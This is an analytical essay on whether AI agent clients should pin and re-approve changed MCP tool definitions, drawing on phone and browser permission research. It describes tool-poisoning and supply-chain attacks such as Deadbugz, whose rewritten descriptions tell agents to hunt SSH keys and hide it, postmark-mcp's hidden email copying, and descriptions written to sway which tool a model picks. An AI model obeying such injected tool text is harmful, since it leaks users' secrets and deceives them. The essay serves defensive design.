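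Android 6, released in October 2015, replaced the list of permissions shown at installation with requests at the moment of use, but it still automatically approved a new permission if the user had already granted another in the same group. Calciati and colleagues compared successive versions of apps and found that about 17% of those from ApkPure, an independent app store, and about 7% of those in AndroZoo, a research archive, had at some point added a permission that Android would grant automatically.

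Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, found such additions in 17% of 2.24 million apps in a larger AndroZoo sample. They also confirmed on phones running Android 16 that updates still gain permissions this way in all nine groups they tested. The 17% may be somewhat too high, because for about 23% of the apps with such additions, the two versions compared came from different app stores. Some of these pairs may have been regional variants rather than updates that anyone received.

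Calciati and colleagues analyzed the code of apps and found that they used at least 56% of the permissions they were granted automatically. The researchers also ran 400 app files by hand and looked closely at the most suspicious. One was a children's quiz game that first requested access to the list of accounts on the phone. Two days later, a new version added access to contacts, which is in the same permission group, and sent the user's entire contact list to a server. If the update had triggered a permission prompt, many parents could have sensibly decided whether to let a quiz game read the user's contacts without knowing anything about the developer.

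However, most apps that gain permissions this way are probably harmless. Akanji and colleagues counted an app as likely malware if at least 20 antivirus programs flagged it. This applied to 1.29% of all the apps they compared and to 1.63% of those that had silently gained a permission. Much of this small difference arose because malware tends to request more permissions. After adjusting for this, they found that the odds of a silent gain were only 5% higher for malware than for other apps. Among apps with at least 24 permissions, however, the odds were about twice as high for malware as for other apps.

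These labels apply to whole apps, not to particular updates, so they don't show how often updates are malicious. But they suggest that a program gaining more authority is only weak evidence of malice, and the same is probably true of tools.

Akanji and colleagues also built an app that notifies the user after an update silently adds a permission. On one phone with 214 apps, it sent 23 notices in 96 days, about seven a month. That is close to the eight prompts a month estimated above for SchemaCaps with ten average MCP servers. The researchers consider this a light burden, since people already get dozens of social media alerts a day. But they did not study how users respond to the notices, and a notice takes less effort than a prompt that withholds a tool.

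### How Chrome asks again about extensions

Chrome still asks again when an extension's update adds certain permissions. *Extension Permissions*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, describes the rule. Most permissions have a warning, such as that the extension can read data on certain sites. Chrome compares the warnings for the permissions the update requests with those for the permissions the user has already granted. If there is a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts.

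Chrome doesn't prompt users when an extension's new access falls within the access it already has. An extension that can already read every Google site can add access to Google Maps without a prompt, much as SchemaCaps accepts a schema that allows nothing new. Chrome also doesn't prompt for permissions that its developers consider relatively harmless. They can make these decisions in advance because Chrome defines the permissions, whereas any MCP server can invent its own arguments. Defining the permissions also lets Chrome describe most requests in one sentence.

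In *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions*, Palant (2017) complained that Firefox's early prompts for extension updates asked users for approval even when an update reduced an extension's permissions. Palant's own extension worked on Google's search pages and several other sites, but the prompt named only three sites and gave no way to see the rest, so some users suspected an attack. Palant began to doubt whether adding more search engines was worthwhile. A comparison of old and new tool definitions would cause similar suspicion if it showed only part of a long change.

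Developers can lose many users when they ask for consent again. Maddock, who makes an extension for watching videos with friends, reports losing 50,000 users within a few days because of an update that added required permissions (*I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*). On a normal day, by comparison, about 700 people uninstalled the extension. Maddock needed only to let a website open two pop-up windows, but the permission that allowed this also covered settings for the camera, microphone and location, and Chrome's prompt mentioned them all.

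Some users clearly read this prompt, because they asked Maddock about it on the extension's chat server and in the Chrome Web Store. But Maddock thinks most of the users lost hadn't used the extension for some time. Chrome disables an extension until the user accepts, so ignoring the prompt reduced the number of active users just as reading it and refusing did. The figure of 50,000 therefore doesn't show how many people made a decision.

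GrungeL (2023), in *Questions about disabled users and Chrome Store stats*, describes accidentally changing one web address in an extension's list of permissions, which led Chrome to disable the extension for many users. GrungeL immediately republished the previous version, but another participant in the discussion explained that this removed the prompt without turning the extension back on. Users then had to find the extension in their settings and enable it themselves.

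A client that pins tool definitions could avoid this problem. If the server restores the approved definition, the hashes match again, and the client can make the tool available without asking anyone.

Even users who pay attention may find it hard to tell whether a request is legitimate. When the password manager 1Password added a permission to its Chrome extension, Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the change. 1Password published a support page saying that the request was "genuine and safe to approve". One user wrote in the forum thread *1password and secure wallet requires new permissions* that they had suspected a scam or hack when the prompt appeared without notice. The suspicion was sensible because a password manager would be a valuable target, but the user couldn't tell from the prompt whether the request was legitimate and had to rely on the publisher.

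### Attacks that need no new permission

Chrome asks users only about added permissions, so the new owner of an extension can replace its code without prompting them. The security researcher John Tuckner demonstrated this by buying an extension and sending its users a harmless update, which passed through the Chrome Web Store within hours, according to CyberScoop. Google reviews updates, but Tuckner argues that it lacks the resources to examine every change of owner or code.

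Criminals have used the same method. QuickLens, an extension for searching with images, had about 7,000 users and a "Featured" badge from Google when it changed owners in February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an update about two weeks later kept the original features but removed security protections from every web page. The updated extension also checked an outside server every five minutes for code to run. Someone who inspected the extension's files would not have found the attacker's main code, because the extension downloaded that code only while running.

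eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware* notes that the QuickLens update also expanded the extension's permissions, so it is not a clear case of an attack within existing permissions. Under its rule, Chrome would have prompted users only if the added permissions produced a new warning.

Other developers seem to have collected permissions early to avoid a later prompt. Palant's *Why browser extension games need access to all websites* (2023) describes games with code that could never run, seemingly included only to make their access to every website look necessary. Palant expected their makers to release malicious updates later. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026) describes a fake version of Google's Authenticator app that requested broad permissions it didn't need and contained dormant code, apparently for the same purpose. Palant and DomainTools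 based their predictions of attacks on how the extensions were built and did not report that the harmful updates had arrived.

A publisher could get around SchemaCaps in the same way, by first releasing a version of a tool whose arguments accept almost anything. Every later schema would fit inside the approved one, and the client would never prompt the user again. To prevent this, the client would have to flag overly broad schemas at the first approval. It could not rely on users to catch them, since few Android users looked at permissions when they installed an app.

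Attackers can also begin with an update that looks reassuring. Google removed the extension *AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI* from its store in January 2026 for stealing people's conversations with AI systems. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* reports that the extension's publisher later released a clean version and admitted the wrongdoing, but two weeks after that sent out another unwanted payload, this time to make money from users. The extension had 200,000 users in August 2026. People who accepted the clean version because the publisher seemed to have reformed would have been wrong to trust the next one.

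### Requests at the moment of use

Android's designers originally avoided asking for permissions while people were using an app, because they feared that too many prompts would teach users to press "OK" every time. Felt and colleagues note that many studies had found people clicking through security dialogs that interrupted a task. But people also ignored the list of permissions shown at installation, and they couldn't tell from it what an app would do with its access. A request that appears when an app first uses a permission gives them a clue, because they know what they were trying to do at the time.

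Akanji and colleagues cite work by Wijesekera and colleagues, who found that people's willingness to grant a permission varied significantly with context, and that they later regretted many of their grants. Someone may be happy to share their location while looking for a restaurant but not while reading the news. A system that reuses the first answer doesn't account for that difference. In Chrome, an extension that gives up an optional permission the user granted can later take it back without a prompt.

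Asking at first use can still spare many people a prompt. Maddock stopped losing users by making the new permission optional, so the extension requested it only when someone needed the feature. A client could treat the `shell` argument in Desktop Commander similarly, letting the tool work as before and asking the user only when the agent first tried to choose an interpreter. The prompt could show the chosen interpreter and the command it would run, which are easier to judge than a schema change.

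But the agent can use a new argument only if the model has read its description, which may contain hidden instructions. A client could therefore delay the question this way only if something else had already checked the new text.

### Reminders and automatic withdrawal

Phones also remind people about access they granted earlier. Since iOS 13, iPhones have shown people a map of where an app used their location in the background and asked whether to keep allowing it. Unlike the list of permissions shown at installation, a reminder like this shows how the app has used its access.

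Akanji and colleagues cite Almuhimedi and colleagues, who found that users didn't know how often apps accessed their location and were surprised when they saw the records. That surprise gives people a reason to reconsider a permission they had forgotten, though it doesn't protect them by itself.

An MCP client could provide similar reminders from its record of tool calls. After the WhatsApp attack, for example, it could have reported that the agent had sent every recent message to the same unfamiliar number. That would have been too late to prevent the theft, but the user could have stopped further messages. Such a reminder would also work if the attacker's instructions had been in the first definition, which a pin would have preserved.

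Since Android 11, the phone withdraws an app's sensitive permissions if nobody opens it for several months, without requiring a decision from the user. The app has to ask again if someone returns to it. Akanji and colleagues point out that this does not stop apps still in use from silently gaining permissions within a group.

Automatic withdrawal could be even more useful for agent tools, because a tool's description can mislead the model when nobody uses the tool. A client that stopped loading tools after a few months without use would reduce this risk and show fewer re-approval prompts. Maddock's experience suggests that many people keep software they no longer use and don't mind losing it.

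### When people made real choices

The studies and cases differ too much to show exactly how much each feature of a request matters, but several features seem to help, including rarity. The students became less careful as they saw more warnings and partly recovered after a break, and some Android users stopped reading a list that appeared for nearly every app.

People also responded to concrete consequences. The participant who rejected a social networking app worried that it would post their exact location. Felt and colleagues recommended that requests describe risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with a statement that the app could use up the owner's data allowance. For a changed tool, that would mean telling users that the agent can now send files to any web address, not just that the schema has a new field.

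Refusing also has to be easy. The students could pick another app, and Maddock's inactive users lost nothing by leaving the extension disabled, but someone who disliked one permission on Android's old installation list had to give up the app. Android still has a milder form of this problem. It can ask for access to photos alone, but its settings have a single switch for photos and videos, so users can't withdraw access to videos without withdrawing access to photos too. A client that lets users refuse a changed tool but keep the server's other tools avoids the worst of this problem, though users may still have to accept an argument they don't want or lose a useful tool.

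Finally, people need to care about the answer. Many have a view on whether an app should see their location or contacts, just as Claude Code's users have views on plans for their own work, and they are the best judges of such preferences. But users usually can't see the facts that determine whether a developer is malicious. The experiment with students avoided this difficulty by telling them which permissions to refuse.

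Some re-approval prompts, such as "May the agent choose its own command interpreter?", mostly ask what the user wants to allow. The experience with phone and browser permissions is fairly relevant to these. But when a server has rewritten a paragraph of a tool's description, the user has to work out whether the new wording would mislead the model. People's ability to decide who may see their photos is little evidence of how well they would do that.

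## What a changed text can and cannot show a reviewer

Even a user who compares the old and new definitions word by word at every re-approval prompt may miss an attack, depending on what the attacker changed. Some malicious changes are obvious in the text, some look like ordinary improvements, and some leave the text as it was.

### Four kinds of malicious change

The easiest change to catch is an openly suspicious instruction, such as a new description for a text-formatting tool that tells the agent to look for SSH keys. The user doesn't need to understand schemas or know the publisher to spot it, because formatting text never requires a key. The WhatsApp attack also used this kind of instruction.

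A new argument that looks reasonable but widens a tool's authority is harder to judge. Ameur and colleagues built a test server with a tool that sent reports to a fixed team address, then updated it so that the agent could copy in other recipients. The server's inbox contained a planted instruction to forward reports to an outsider. Under the old schema, the client would have refused a call that added the outsider. After the update, the report went to the outsider unless the client withheld the tool. The researchers used a script that always followed the planted instruction, so the test shows what the update made possible but not how often a real model would follow it.

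An honest developer may write such an update, and someone else may exploit it later. A careful reviewer would then find no sign of malice, but could still decide whether the agent needs to copy reports to other people.

Some of these changes are also easy to overlook. A schema that used to reject unlisted arguments can be made to accept them by changing one technical setting, without naming any new argument. Ameur and colleagues found this in 129 of the 580 backward-compatible schema changes they identified in real servers. Most readers would probably see nothing to object to, but the agent could then send arguments that no reviewer had seen.

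An innocuous change of wording can alter which tool the model picks. Suppose an agent has two weather tools, and one publisher adds "gives the most accurate and up-to-date forecasts" to its description. The new text contains no instruction, and an honest publisher might write it as advertising. But the model may now choose this tool over the other and send the user's requests to a different company.

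Huang and colleagues mention experiments by other researchers, who used descriptions to manipulate several models' preferences. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Yeon and colleagues that measured how reliably an agent picks the right tool when competing descriptions are adapted to mislead it. After ten rounds of adaptation, the rate of correct choices the researchers could guarantee had fallen to about 20%.

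Even a careful user is unlikely to notice when a reworded description changes which tool the model chooses, because the effect depends on the descriptions of the other tools, which the permission prompt doesn't show. A client could run some typical requests with the old and new wording and report whether the model's choice changed, but this would require extra model calls at every update.

Finally, a publisher can change what a tool does without changing its definition, as in the Daily Wallpaper example, and the user then gets no prompt.

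### How postmark-mcp stole email

This last kind of change occurred in September 2025 in postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. Koi Security, the company that discovered the problem, calls the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The developer had copied the code from Postmark's official library and published it on npm under the same name.

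The first 15 versions worked as advertised. The developer released the next one, 1.0.16, on 17 September (The Hacker News, 2025). It had one additional line of code, which added a hidden recipient to every email so that the developer received copies of users' messages, including any password resets and invoices.

Koi Security writes of this version that "Nothing else changes". By that account, the tool's text stayed the same, so a client that had pinned it would not have asked for re-approval. A confirmation prompt before each email would have shown the user only the intended recipient, because the server added the hidden one after it received the agent's call.

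A re-approval prompt could even have falsely reassured users. If the developer had corrected a spelling mistake in the description in the same release, users would have seen a harmless edit and might have concluded the whole update was safe.

Koi Security's figures for the damage are rough. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, and the company guessed that a fifth were in active use. From this it estimated that some 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi Security sells software that screens such packages, so it has an interest in the threat looking large.

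Its account also suggests that the developer built up trust over a long time, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the harmful version. When Koi Security contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Copies already installed kept working and forwarding email.

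### Other attacks in 2025 and 2026

Within a week, Koi Security reported a second case. A package called mcp-runcommand-server, which let agents run commands, had been harmless since its publication on 6 September 2025. On 30 September its developer released a version that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. One part of the malicious code ran during installation and another when the server started. The attacker therefore had access before a client could have compared the tool's definition with the approved one.

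Honest publishers can also distribute malicious updates unknowingly. In November 2025 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected many npm packages. It ran before installation finished and stole passwords, access tokens and similar credentials (Qualys, 2025). One victim was Postman, a developer tools company unrelated to Postmark. Postman's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack* lists 51 infected versions of 17 packages. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that Postman's official MCP server was also affected. TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem* names two more MCP servers, mcp-echarts and mcp-mermaid, among the packages hit in a later wave.

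Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, describes a February 2026 attack that used malicious packages with names similar to popular ones. Once installed, the packages added the attackers' own MCP server to programs such as Cursor. They didn't alter any tool the user had approved.

The case most like the fact-of-the-day attack is Deadbugz, a campaign from August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server with two tools, one that formats text and one that summarises it. The server counts each client's tool calls and, after the third, replaces the ordinary descriptions with instructions to look for SSH keys, cloud passwords and other secrets, and to hide this from the user. Someone who tries the server briefly before approving it sees only harmless text.

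A client that pinned tool definitions would have caught the change the next time it fetched the tool list, and a user who read the permission prompt would almost certainly have refused. But the server also sent malicious text through its MCP prompts, ready-made messages that a server can offer alongside its tools, and a pin that covers only tools would miss that text.

The attacker tried to spread Deadbugz by proposing changes to other people's projects on GitHub. One account submitted 23 proposals in 74 minutes. When Fogel reviewed them, the projects' owners had closed 19, and four were still open. None had been merged, and Fogel names no victims.

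| Incident | What the attacker changed | Would a text pin have triggered a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | One line of code | No |
| mcp-runcommand-server | Code run at installation and at launch | Probably not, and too late in any case |
| Postman's MCP server | Code run at installation | Probably not, and too late in any case |
| mcp-echarts, mcp-mermaid | Code in new versions | Probably not |
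| SANDWORM_MODE | Added a new server | No, since no approved tool changed |
| Deadbugz | Tool descriptions and MCP prompts | Yes, for the tool descriptions |

Re-approval would clearly have helped in one of these six cases, and that one has no known victims. In April 2026, before Deadbugz, the security vendor PolicyLayer (2026) also found no confirmed rug pull with named victims.

This record probably understates how often attackers change text, because of where researchers look. Security companies routinely scan npm packages, and anyone can compare two published versions. But there is no public history of the descriptions a remote server has sent, and the server can send different ones to different people. Attackers also had little reason to avoid changing text, since most clients didn't check it.

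### Testing what a tool does

ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, compares a tool's behaviour with its earlier behaviour and ignores its description:

1. When someone first accepts a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid inputs from its schema and records the answers.
2. It removes details that change from call to call, such as timestamps.
3. Later, it secretly picks some of the recorded inputs, sends them to the tool again and compares the answers with the old ones.
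4. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it refuses the tool.

Seven of the 59 published tools that the researchers followed for 77 days drifted, but none of the changes looked malicious. Three of the seven reported the weather. Another recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers moved steadily away from the originals until, after 55 days, they had nothing in common. The last three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation. Each of these changes could cause a false alarm, although the rule that Chen and colleagues later applied to the final round of data refused only three of the seven tools.

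They then tested whether ProbeID protects an agent. A language model worked on 16 tasks using servers that the researchers had secretly replaced with versions that gave some wrong answers. The definitions were identical, so no text pin could have detected the replacement.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong answer | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks affected by a wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
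| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

ProbeID refused nothing when the servers were genuine. The benchmark counted every task as a success even when the agent received wrong answers, so a user who judged the agent by whether it finished its work would not have noticed the problem.

All 20 remaining wrong answers came from two tools, and repeating the same test inputs would never have revealed that either had been replaced. One tool calculated a property of a matrix that the agent had stored earlier, but ProbeID's inputs named matrices that didn't exist, so the original tool and its replacement returned the same error. The other converted several units at once, and ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it, none of which exposed the change.

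A tool that misbehaves only occasionally is also hard to catch. If it gives wrong answers to a share φ of inputs, then *m* random inputs include at least one of these with probability 1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ. For a tool that is wrong one time in 20, the probability is about 81% with 32 inputs. But one wrong answer may not be enough for ProbeID to refuse a tool, because it has to tolerate small differences in the answers of some honest tools. In a separate test, it accepted replacements that misbehaved only occasionally for 14 of 22 tools, even with 512 inputs. Chen and colleagues later tried stricter rules that caught these replacements, but one of the rules also refused every honest update that changed a tool's answers.

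Behavioural tests don't remove the need for approval, because when an honest update changes a tool's answers, someone has to decide whether to accept the new behaviour as the reference.

ProbeID would also have missed the theft by postmark-mcp, because the hidden copy did not affect the answer that the agent received. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this kind of data theft. Each test of an email tool also sends a message unless the tool runs in an isolated environment. ProbeID needs many extra calls too: 135,111 for 269 checks in the test with genuine servers. A simpler test for identical answers worked about as well with 32 inputs per check, but it works poorly for tools whose answers naturally vary.

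### Why pinning code works only on the user's own computer

Pinning the package version would have protected people who already used postmark-mcp. Someone who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept running the harmless program whatever the developer published later, because the files were on their own computer and the developer couldn't replace them without an update.

Fixing only the server's version isn't quite enough. The three tools in ProbeID's survey that changed after a reinstallation had kept the same version numbers, but their developers allowed a wide range of versions for a library the tools relied on. The reinstallation apparently brought in a different one. The change was harmless, but a malicious library could arrive the same way. Users can prevent this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every library a program needs.

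Users have to update eventually, because updates also fix security flaws, but waiting first gives other people time to find an attack. A one-week delay would have kept users away from Postman's infected packages, which were gone by 24 November, three days after the date Qualys gives for the start of the campaign. It would have been too short for postmark-mcp, because Koi Security published its findings at least eight days after the harmful release.

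The user of a remote server has no files to pin, because the program runs on the operator's computers. Even a locally installed tool may depend on a remote service. For example, the tool that recommended Amazon's documentation ran at a fixed version, but its answers changed, apparently because the service it queried had changed.

Text pins and code pins suit different attacks. Malicious code on a user's computer can steal files without involving the model. The operator of a remote server can't reach those files directly and has to get the agent to send them, usually by giving it instructions. If the instructions are in a tool's description, re-approval can expose them. Re-approval is therefore most useful for remote servers, where pinning code is least useful. But neither kind of pin stops a remote operator from misusing data the agent sends it during normal work, or from putting instructions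 in a tool's results.

### What a usable prompt would show

Some text can reach the model without being visible in an approval window, so the window must show exactly what the model receives. Huang and colleagues found that users typically don't see complete tool descriptions while an agent is working. If a client pinned the full text but displayed a shortened version, people would be approving text they hadn't seen.

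Beyond that, the prompt should show only the difference between the old and new definitions. Experience with browser warnings and Firefox's partial list of websites suggests putting the whole comparison in the prompt, not behind a link. ChatGPT already gives administrators in large organisations this kind of comparison.

New powers need a plain-language explanation, like those Felt and colleagues recommended for phone permissions. SchemaCaps can find the argument that widened, but someone still has to write the explanation. A rewritten tool description is harder to explain, because a program would probably need a language model to summarise it, and the attacker's text could mislead that model too. The user should therefore see the changed text next to any summary.

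The prompt should also name the publisher and say whether the publisher has changed since the last approval. With postmark-mcp, a user could have noticed from the name at installation that the package didn't come from Postmark, but the name would not have helped with the harmful update, which came from the same developer. The client also needs a publisher name that the server can't invent, which the signatures proposed in ETDI would provide.

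Finally, users should learn whether the publisher announced a new version. Deadbugz changed its descriptions after three calls, with no release that could explain the change. An unannounced change to an existing tool deserves more suspicion than one with a version number and release notes. But some honest servers adapt their tools to the user's project, so an unannounced change doesn't prove an attack. An announced version can still be unsafe, since postmark-mcp's harmful code arrived in one.

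The user tests described earlier showed that a warning's layout and varied appearance make a difference, but those tests used other prompts. It is still a matter of judgement whether a comparison of the old and new texts, a plain summary, a publisher's name or a version notice helps people refuse a malicious tool definition. Researchers could test this by adapting Anthropic's experiment to hide one harmful definition among ordinary updates and show each group of users a different prompt.
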